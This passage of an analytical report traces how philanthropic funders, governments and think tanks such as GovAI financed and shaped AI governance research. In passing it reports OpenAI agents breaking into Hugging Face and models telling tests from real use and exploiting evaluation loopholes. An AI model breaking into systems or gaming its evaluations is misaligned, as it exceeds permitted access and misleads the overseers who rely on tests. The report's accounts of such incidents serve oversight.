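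Zwetsloot, answering for Horizon, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, and the backgrounds of the first class support this to some extent. One AI fellow had been an organizer for Data for Black Lives, a group that Bordelon later listed among those trying to counter Open Philanthropy's influence. Another had worked on algorithmic fairness and went to a project on equity in public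 technology.

But a funder can shape a programme without screening anyone, by choosing which subjects to pay for. Open Philanthropy paid only for AI and biosecurity fellows in the first class, and it regarded both subjects as possible sources of catastrophe. Offices could not use the scheme to get extra staff for other subjects, such as housing or pensions.

The charge of secrecy is weaker. Fortune (2023) summarised the Politico article as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" exerting influence, yet Open Philanthropy's website had listed the first fellows and their hosts since 2022. Horizon was less open about its funding. Zwetsloot called it independent but did not tell Bordelon what share of its budget still came from its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Of that, $11.8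 million, or 39 per cent, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on other donors' money, so Moskovitz's full share could be higher. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no government or corporate funding. That rules out direct payments by AI companies but not gifts from their shareholders.

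There is little evidence that the fellows changed any policy. Photographs show two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would help draft legislation. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Bordelon did not identify a clause that a fellow had written or a senator who changed position on a fellow's advice. The fellows had access at the right time, which is necessary for the claim that they tilted policy but does not prove it.

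Later criticism has the same gap. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on limits on chip exports to China, and found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention work on export controls. It also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon told the paper that host organizations decide what fellows do. By the Examiner's count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, which makes a party bias unlikely but is little evidence for or against a bias towards particular risks.

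Stretton's objection does not depend on any of this, since a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. But the fellows would be hard to replace. Supporters and critics alike told Bordelon that the network had grown because Washington was short of staff who understood technology, and Zwetsloot said he would prefer permanent government experts who made programmes like his unnecessary. Until Congress pays for such experts, an office that turns down a Horizon fellow may have nobody on staff who can assess what an AI company's lobbyist tells it.

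## How philanthropic money turned questions into programmes

A standing research programme has to pay salaries for longer than a fellowship does, and Open Philanthropy became the largest philanthropic source of that money. The organization, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates and recommends grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them.

### From a neglected subject to a payroll

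Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from late 2020, opens with an example of what a grant can achieve. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Carnegie's president arranged for the task force's researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that year to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. One of the researchers, Ash Carter, helped draft the bill. The task force's report might have gone unread without that briefing.

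Open Philanthropy wanted to find similar openings in work on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought few people in AI governance shared this focus, because the problems were speculative and further off than most organizations plan for. It said its priorities overlapped with Dafoe's but were not identical.

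Open Philanthropy was also wary of grants that might do harm. Its post gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise no effect. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. Open Philanthropy thought many governance goals carried this risk. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its money into research, training and advice, and had no concrete list of goals to promote. Such reasoning favours agenda items that involve measurement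 or analysis over those that commit the funder to a particular institution.

Funders often looked for a researcher before a host institution. Of the 37 grants that Open Philanthropy listed for 2015 to 2020, eleven are labelled with a researcher's name. Two of these name Dafoe, at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. When he moved, Open Philanthropy continued its support, recommending £323,646 for his research on the global politics of advanced AI. It was already funding Dafoe in 2017, the year he wrote the first draft of his agenda, so its later grants in the same area are weak evidence that the finished text persuaded it.

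More recently, the funder has sometimes identified a gap and then looked for someone to fill it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, calls this "active grantmaking". Staff work out what a missing organization should do, headhunt a founder, and persuade that person to take the money. The plan then changes to suit the founder's strengths and opinions. This takes far more staff time than judging applications, but it makes the funder something close to a policy entrepreneur, because the funder supplies the idea as well as the money.

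Funders also write their own research agendas. Coefficient Giving worked with outside advisers to list research areas for a call for proposals on technical AI safety, which closed in April 2025, and expected to spend about $40 million on it.

Until January 2026, applicants with their own ideas on AI governance could respond to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. They first sent a short expression of interest, and promising applicants then submitted a full proposal. A staff member investigated the proposals that advanced, and applicants could revise their plans with that person before agreeing a budget. An agenda question could change a good deal at this stage, before the host had hired anyone to answer it. Coefficient Giving has since moved staff from this call to looking for gaps itself.

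### Gifts, projects and programmes

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. The funder's main decision was to trust Matheny with the money, and he chose to spend it on a training programme and a research fund.

A project grant funds a topic chosen in advance. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford AI Cybersecurity Project* describes a grant of $264,666 over two years for work on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin. The topic closely matches the agenda item on securing model weights. Open Philanthropy called the money a "gift" even though it had specified the subject and the leaders, so the word does not reliably indicate how much freedom a recipient has.

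A multi-year programme grant pays for a field of work and the people in it. The host organisation chooses the questions within the funder's limits.

| Form | Who chooses the questions | What happens when the money ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary gift | The head of the receiving organization | The head finds other money for the work or drops it | RAND, $2.5 million |
| Project grant | The funder and the project leader, in advance | Work stops after the planned output unless a funder renews it | Oxford, securing AI against theft |
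| Multi-year programme grant | The host, within a field the funder has chosen | Posts lapse unless the host has raised new money | Oxford, technical AI governance |

General support is funding that an organization can spend on its own priorities. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support (November 2024)* (2024) records $400,000 over two years on these terms. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for projects, and expected the recipient's plans to resemble its past successes. The freedom to choose research questions therefore went mainly to organizations whose earlier choices the funder had liked.

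According to the call, first grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal if the work went well. A new group funded on those terms has to show results quickly, which makes it hard to start on a question that needs five years of groundwork.

Funders could change their plans after inviting proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in early February 2026. Later that month, the funder said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than it had announced. It still funded forecasting from its AI budget. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $68 million renewal from that budget over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. This is more than double its support for Epoch over the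 previous four years.

### What £4.25 million pays for at Oxford

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a technical AI governance programme within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) says the programme will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who do "technical analysis that can support the effective governance of AI". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* uses much the same definition. The shared wording suggests that the funder, host and agenda writers used a common vocabulary, but doesn't show who used it first.

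The grant comes to about £1.06 million a year, or $1.36 million at the exchange rate Good Ventures used. That is within Coefficient Giving's usual range for a first grant, so only its length is unusual.

Good Ventures does not give the number of posts, so this estimate uses assumed costs rather than Oxford's pay scales. If a postdoctoral researcher costs £75,000 a year, including pension and a share of overheads, and a postgraduate student costs £40,000 in fees and living expenses, eight of each would cost £920,000 a year, leaving about £143,000 for visitors, computing and events. If both costs were a third higher, the same £920,000 would pay for six of each. A reasonable guess is therefore 12 to 16 students and researchers at a time, or fewer if Oxford spends heavily on visiting professors.

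The grant's four-year term affects whom Oxford can take on. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so the grant can fully fund students who start when it does, but anyone who starts in its third year will need other money to finish. Postdoctoral contracts are shorter and fit more easily within the term.

In pounds, the award is about 13 times the 2018 gift for Dafoe's research at the same university. It was meant to build a group that could outlast any individual member, whereas the gift supported one professor and his subject. The award alone does not make the work a programme on the four-grade scale.

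### How much depends on one funder

No public total exists for philanthropic spending on AI governance alone. The nearest figures cover AI safety as a whole, including laboratory research. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, collects them from public statements and describes many as best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
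| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
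| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

With the smaller funders included, the digest's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's own count is lower, at $351 million, which would reduce its share to about 70 per cent. For 2026, the expected total is about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share is about 56 per cent. The 2026 figures are especially uncertain. Longview's, for example, comes from doubling the growth in its total giving over the first half of the year.

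Governance funding could be more or less concentrated than this. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants at $157 million in 2025. If Coefficient Giving's $351 million includes governance, at most $194 million went to governance, security, training and everything else.

Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The couple's share of the AI grants was probably higher than these totals imply, because The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors' money had gone mostly to global health. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually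 use up their fortune. Grantees therefore have a reason to look for other donors, even while the grants are growing.

Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew very fast in 2026. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's research director in 2024.

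Other donors are smaller, and some have different priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organizations in 2025, with about 86 per cent of the money going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Tallinn's published priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The grants described in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* include $500,000 to make the technology industry answerable for spreading prosperity and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say over AI. These grants are closer to Dafoe's questions about redistribution than most catastrophic-risk funding, but the whole round is less than 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year.

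The newest money comes from the AI companies' own shareholders. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund for technical safety and governance, which expects a surge of philanthropic money and too few organizations to absorb it. Much of that money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if the companies' valuations fall, the budget for scrutinising them falls too, possibly when scrutiny is most needed. Donors can protect grantees by selling shares early or paying grants several years in advance. But their wealth would still come from the companies under examination, as it already does in part for Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

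### Who decides which questions get staff

Critics of this arrangement say that one donor's worldview decides which agenda items anybody is paid to work on. Their best evidence comes from 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, including digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have moral standing. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the work.

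Moskovitz defended the decision in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*. He said that he had limited energy for defending grants he felt unsure about, and that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone, replied that a movement that ignores whether the minds it hopes to control matter morally has "pretty seriously lost its path". A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* thought the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant digital sentience funding as a result, but called the estimate speculative. The group had found some replacement funds but no long-term commitments. In October 2025 Good Ventures reopened both digital minds and right-of-centre AI policy to proposals.

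Coefficient Giving's governance call also fits the criticism. It covered technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis, and excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. Most of the twelve agenda items fit those six areas. Redistribution and positive visions do not appear in them, although both are in the agenda of a researcher the same funder had supported from 2017.

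Treaty verification, another of Dafoe's items, is evidence against the criticism. Coefficient Giving's post seeking founders lists technology for verifying international AI treaties among the gaps it wants to fill. The donor agrees with the agenda and is willing to pay, but it has too few promising applications because there aren't enough people to lead the work or grantmakers to find them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the head of a grantmaking team says that grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The donor's worldview limits what it will fund, but within those limits a good deal depends on the judgement of a few employees.

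Defenders reply that hardly anyone else would have paid. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that organizations such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. Redwood had just helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The defence is convincing in this case, because an obvious alternative funder was OpenAI itself, whose money would have compromised the inquiry.

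It is less convincing for the field as a whole, because the main funder may have helped to keep other donors out. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to support his work on grant schemes meant to bring in more donors, and had repeatedly discouraged it. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's money could diversify funding, since it would only pass through another fund. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for running costs, not to give away. Moskovitz largely agreed with Habryka, saying that having Good Ventures as the sole funder had obstructed diversification, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost.

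The other defence is that hosts control what they publish. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions specify subjects and sometimes leaders, but not findings. Its governance call welcomed applicants who disagreed with its staff, though it advised that familiarity with its outlook would improve their chances. Berger has warned colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". These are the funder's own statements, and it would be stronger evidence if a grantee published conclusions damaging to the funder's position and then had its grant renewed.

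Editorial control also does little to answer the complaint about which subjects get funded. Oxford can choose its researchers and publish whatever they find about technical governance, but it cannot use the grant to hire someone to study how to share the wealth from AI. Grantees may also avoid some subjects without being told to, because they expect to apply for renewal. Habryka told Moskovitz that the 2024 decision was having this kind of effect. Moskovitz took his word for it, said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

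## How governments commissioned the research

Governments have commissioned research on advanced AI on stricter terms than most donors set. Officials write a specification listing the tasks, outputs and dates, then either hold a tender, in which outside organizations bid for the work, or invite grant applications. They can also make a direct award without competition if they can show that only one supplier is suitable.

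Writing the specification usually changes the question. Shevlane and colleagues asked in 2023 for tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm, which could occupy a research group for a decade. No contractor can promise to settle that by a given March, but a contractor can promise workshops, a set of tests and a written procedure, so officials ask for those. The UK's AI taskforce worked in even shorter steps in 2023, when it commissioned DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) in phases, one of which covered months two and three. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs AISI.)

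### An action plan for the State Department

In late 2022, the US State Department gave a small company called Gladstone AI a $250,000 contract to study the security risks of advanced AI. The contract came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release did not prompt the study, though it probably explains some of the attention the result received.

In February 2024 the company delivered its plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which set out what the US government should do to make advanced AI safer and more secure. Harris, Harris and Beall warned of risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction and, as Claims Journal (2024) reported, named competition between the leading AI companies as a key driver. This is Dafoe's question about race dynamics, in terms familiar to a foreign ministry that negotiates on the spread of weapons. According to WORLD's *Report commissioned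 by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, the plan also covered theft of AI technology by foreign actors and the companies' loss of control. They considered self-regulation inadequate and proposed five lines of effort, starting with interim measures. Later steps included a regulatory agency, so the plan also advanced the agenda item on registration and licensing.

Gladstone had turned questions into proposals that a government could adopt. But the State Department cannot license American companies, and creating a new regulator would have required an act of Congress. According to a disclaimer on the plan's first page, the authors' views are not those of the department or the government. The authors could therefore recommend measures that no official had endorsed, and officials could ignore the recommendations.

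The work counts as a "project" on the four-grade scale. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* lists a later Air Force contract with a firm called Gladstone.AI, Inc., to modernise flight tests with AI. If this is the same company, the government kept buying from it, but on a different subject.

### Risk tests for the EU's AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The Office has some technical staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. In 2025, the Office turned to outside contractors for specialised tests.

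The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9.08 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety groups to bid, lists the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyber lot at €2 million, which leaves €3.48 million for the other three. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives the bid deadline as 25 August 2025.

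The tasks in the five risk lots follow roughly the same order:

1. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could come about, and set thresholds for concern.
2. They fit existing public tests to those scenarios and build new tests that only the Commission will hold.
3. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.
4. They carry out complex studies on request. One kind, an uplift study, checks whether people do a harmful task better with a model than without it.
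5. They brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

This is the item on testing for dangerous capabilities, written as contract work. The first step also includes setting thresholds, but in 2026, months after the Commission had asked bidders for them, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the link between thresholds and actual harm as an open problem. The contractors have agreed to produce thresholds, but the figures may depend heavily on the judgement of whoever attends the workshops.

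*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces the winners of the first lot. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, leads a group with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling, alongside two other firms. If the group spends the full €1.8 million over the three-year term, the six organizations will receive an average of €100,000 each a year, which might pay for one specialist at each. The project involves GovAI, the center that Dafoe once directed, in the enforcement of the EU AI Act.

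The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot with partners that include the Dutch research organization TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The firm says in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) that the work will run to the end of 2028. Both contracts have years left, so it is too early to say whether the contractors will keep working on these subjects without the Commission's money. The AI Office will still need tests when the contracts end, because the Act gives it a mandate to test for dangerous capabilities.

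### Academics and the Code of Practice

Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The Office appointed academics and other independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Marta Ziosi, first author of the 2026 paper on open problems, vice-chaired other groups. The Office published the Code in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

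Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the law. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should set criteria for accepting risk, test for dangerous capabilities and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. These are three of the twelve agenda items.

It is harder to show that any one agenda document shaped the Code. Around a thousand participants commented on drafts, and developers already had safety policies with some of the same elements. The Ziosi paper came out after the Code, so the difficulties of drafting the Code may instead have shaped the paper's list of research problems.

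The groups that wrote the Code had a good deal of freedom over its wording, but the Act had already fixed its subject, and the Commission had to judge the Code adequate before companies could rely on it. The Code remained in use after the groups had finished their work.

### AISI as a grantmaker

AISI has run two large grant schemes for outside researchers. The UK government announced the Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024, with £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, for instance in hospitals, banks and energy networks. The first round offered £4 million in total and up to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as their developers intend.

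In a grant call, unlike the EU's tender, applicants choose their own questions within a theme. The themes of the Alignment Project and the Systemic Safety Grants don't closely match any of the twelve items. The Alignment Project funds technical safety research, which Dafoe had left largely to others. The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on the places where people use AI, which the agenda documents cover much less than the models themselves.

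A grant of £200,000 might pay two researchers for a year, so most of these projects need another funder to continue. The larger awards could support a small team for longer. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. Their support gives academics money and computing power that the state might not have provided, but it also means that companies help fund research on the safety of their own products.

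AISI also buys advice directly. In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI £63,542.92, without inviting other bids, to review AISI's methods for assessing risk. AISI thus chose and paid its own reviewer, as AI developers often do with auditors, although a public contract notice discloses the reviewer's name and fee.

### A scientific report ordered by governments

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat at AISI, according to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

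The UK government's published specification, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), called for a synthesis of existing literature without policy recommendations, with one version in the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one in the fourth. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, would have the final say over scope, writers and wording. Each country present at the Bletchley summit could nominate an adviser to comment on drafts, and advisers who still disagreed with a near-final text could have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. The interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025, a few weeks late.

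The report comes closest to two agenda items, measuring capabilities and forecasting progress. Bengio and his co-writers collect and weigh others' findings instead of running tests, and a team can finish that work in a year. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), added forecasts and scenarios based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Dafoe, Anderljung and Brundage commented on it informally, and GovAI and RAND were among the civil society reviewers. People who wrote earlier agendas therefore had a chance to influence the text, but the report exists because of the summit.

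The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation and would complement the work of a new United Nations panel. This scope is closer to AISI's remit, which does not centre on bias either. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw names concentration of power among the edition's subjects, but the contents page has no section on it, although it has sections on labour markets and human autonomy.

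The published contracts total £982,820, a small sum for a document that governments across the world helped to review. This excludes the wages of the nine AISI staff named in the secretariat. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records £200,000 to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, for the first report and its interim version. DSIT and Mila entered into that contract in August 2024, three months after the interim version came out. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) announced £720,000 for the next edition, and the DSIT award notice set an end date of 31 March 2026. DSIT (2025) paid another £62,820 for translation.

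Mila received both contracts without competition. Officials argued in 2025 that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that paying them through his institute linked them to him directly. This arrangement protects the writers from pressure by the department, because it does not employ them. It also gives one person, appointed by a minister, control over the scope, the choice of authors and the final wording, and sends the money to his own institute. DSIT says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The published rules support this claim about final decisions, but officials at AISI advise the chair on whom to appoint and coordinate edits after the governments' advisers have commented.

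The work continued after its first contract ended. In January 2025 the UK promised to keep providing the secretariat until governments agreed on a permanent international home, and DSIT said talks at the UN and among the safety institutes would inform the choice. A year later AISI and Mila still shared the secretariat work. The synthesis has a public commitment, named staff and three published versions, so it meets the conditions for a mandate, though a temporary one.

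The UN meanwhile set up its own scientific panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described in July, covers seven domains, including human rights, the economy and child safety. Bengio also chairs the AI safety report, the other scientific assessment available to governments. The United States, which had backed the previous edition of the safety report, commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but did not endorse it.

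### Usefulness, independence and secrecy

In these three cases, officials specified more of the research in advance when it was closer to an official decision. Gladstone had the most freedom to recommend government action, but its client had the least power to carry out the recommendations. Bengio's team controls its conclusions about the evidence but cannot recommend a policy. The AI Office's contractors follow a detailed list of tasks, and the Office can use their tests when deciding whether to restrict a model.

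This exchange is reasonable for work such as testing, where the method matters more than the author's opinions and a regulator needs results in a standard form. It suits questions about power or redistribution less well, because a specification has to start with something officials already want to know, and few of them will pay for a study of whether their own government might abuse AI.

The EU has a strong reason to keep its tests private, because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a leaked test even less useful. But other scientists cannot find mistakes in tests they haven't seen, and a company facing restrictions would want to challenge the evidence. The Office could publish its procedure and reporting template but keep the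 test questions private. Outsiders could then examine the method, though they would still have to trust the Office on the details.

The pool of suppliers is also small. SecureBio (2026) calls its EU work its second major government contract for biological threat tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SaferAI has contracts in Brussels and London, and one of its staff led a chapter of the 2026 safety report. This helps governments, because a specialist who has built a test for one can build the next more quickly. But if Washington, Brussels and London later agree about a model's dangers, they may be relying on the same few people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than three separate findings.

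## How governance think tanks turned agendas into workstreams

GovAI grew out of a research group founded at Yale in 2016 and a programme founded at Oxford in 2017. When it took its present name in 2018, it had five full-time researchers, all inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe reported more than ten pieces of work that year, including his own research agenda, Jeffrey Ding's report with an index for comparing countries' AI potential, and Nick Bostrom's manuscript on technologies that could devastate civilization. Foundations paid for the work, and Open Philanthropy had just awarded the host institute £13.3 million, so none of these projects needed a client.

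For example, in an article the following year, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attackers and defenders shifts as both sides invest more in a conflict. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. This matters for AI because many military uses of AI would scale up things that armies and hackers already do. A defence official would still need a further study of where the turning point lies before acting on the result.

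### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford center depended on his appointment, so GovAI became a nonprofit. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's staff had already considered this, because a nonprofit would have much less administrative work and most of GovAI's network worked outside Oxford. Garfinkel became acting director and, in his review of the year, reported raising $3.8 million, with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, as legal sponsor. GovAI was already outside the university when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

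One reader of the announcement objected that a co-leader employed by DeepMind would have a severe conflict of interest over whether states should regulate AI companies. A GovAI representative replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from relevant decisions, and that GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or academia.

In the same reply, the representative wrote that most of GovAI's work so far had been "fairly foundational", but that more of it had offered concrete advice in the previous year or two. The representative attributed the change to the field maturing, policymakers wanting to regulate AI, and some of the staff wanting to do policy work. The reply came more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release cannot have started the shift, though it may have sped it up.

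### Two years of publications compared

The table below sorts GovAI's formal publications from 2019 and 2025 by the headings in Dafoe's agenda. The lists come from GovAI's report for 2019 and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each work counts once, under the heading closest to its main question. The table excludes opinion pieces and the papers credited to affiliates in the 2019 report.

| Heading in the agenda | 2019 | 2025 | Examples |
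|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 1 (8%) | 10 (36%) | AI that needs less data (2019); forecasts of biological risk (2025) |
| AI politics: international security and control of the technology | 5 (38%) | 0 | Attack and defence; China's interests in AI (2019) |
| AI politics: public opinion, regulation and the economy | 2 (15%) | 13 (46%) | Survey of Americans (2019); supervision of AI developers (2025) |
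| Ideal governance | 4 (31%) | 1 (4%) | The windfall clause (2019); sharing AI's benefits between countries (2025) |
| No clear match | 1 (8%) | 4 (14%) | Near-term and long-term framings of risk (2019); ways to identify and authorise AI agents (2025) |
| Total | 13 | 28 | |

Work on public opinion, regulation and the economy grew most, from two publications to 13, and work on the technical landscape grew from one to ten. The ten include two instalments of the International AI Safety Report and a 44-author paper on the risks of many AI agents interacting, all large collaborations to which GovAI staff contributed only part. Without those three, the technical share in 2025 would be seven out of 25, or 28 per cent, still more than three times the share in 2019.

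The decline of ideal governance is less certain. Bostrom's paper on devastating technologies, counted in this category in 2019, could be classified elsewhere. The four 2025 papers on AI agents could arguably count as work on "institutions and mechanisms", one of Dafoe's headings under ideal governance. With both changes, the share falls only from 23 to 18 per cent. However, the agent papers cover login systems, permissions and incident investigation, and none addresses what kind of world order people should want.

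GovAI's publications on international security fell from five to none. China had been one of its most productive subjects, largely because of Ding, who also wrote a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI that had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Ding is now a professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. None of GovAI's 2025 publications has China in its title. GovAI may be returning to security, since it planned new work for 2026 on how states use AI, including in their armed forces. It also lists among its recent publications one on when general-purpose AI could let drones operate on their own in contested areas.

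### Writing for people who decide

In his 2021 review, Garfinkel described GovAI's mission as building a research community that would help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. By early 2026, the mission was to help "decision-makers" through it. GovAI's short commentaries changed in a similar way. Those from 2021 and early 2022 are about cooperation and how laboratories should share their models. From mid-2023, GovAI timed many of them to official events, and four of them contain advice on the international AI summit series that began at Bletchley.

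By 2025 GovAI had 17 researchers, 40 full-time staff and annual spending of $11.9 million. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April of that year. Two of its teams count as programmes because each has a named leader, its own staff and several publications. The risk management team studies how AI companies set safety thresholds and how outsiders could check whether they keep their commitments, so it covers the agenda items on acceptable risk and independent audits. The threat modelling team works on dangerous capabilities.

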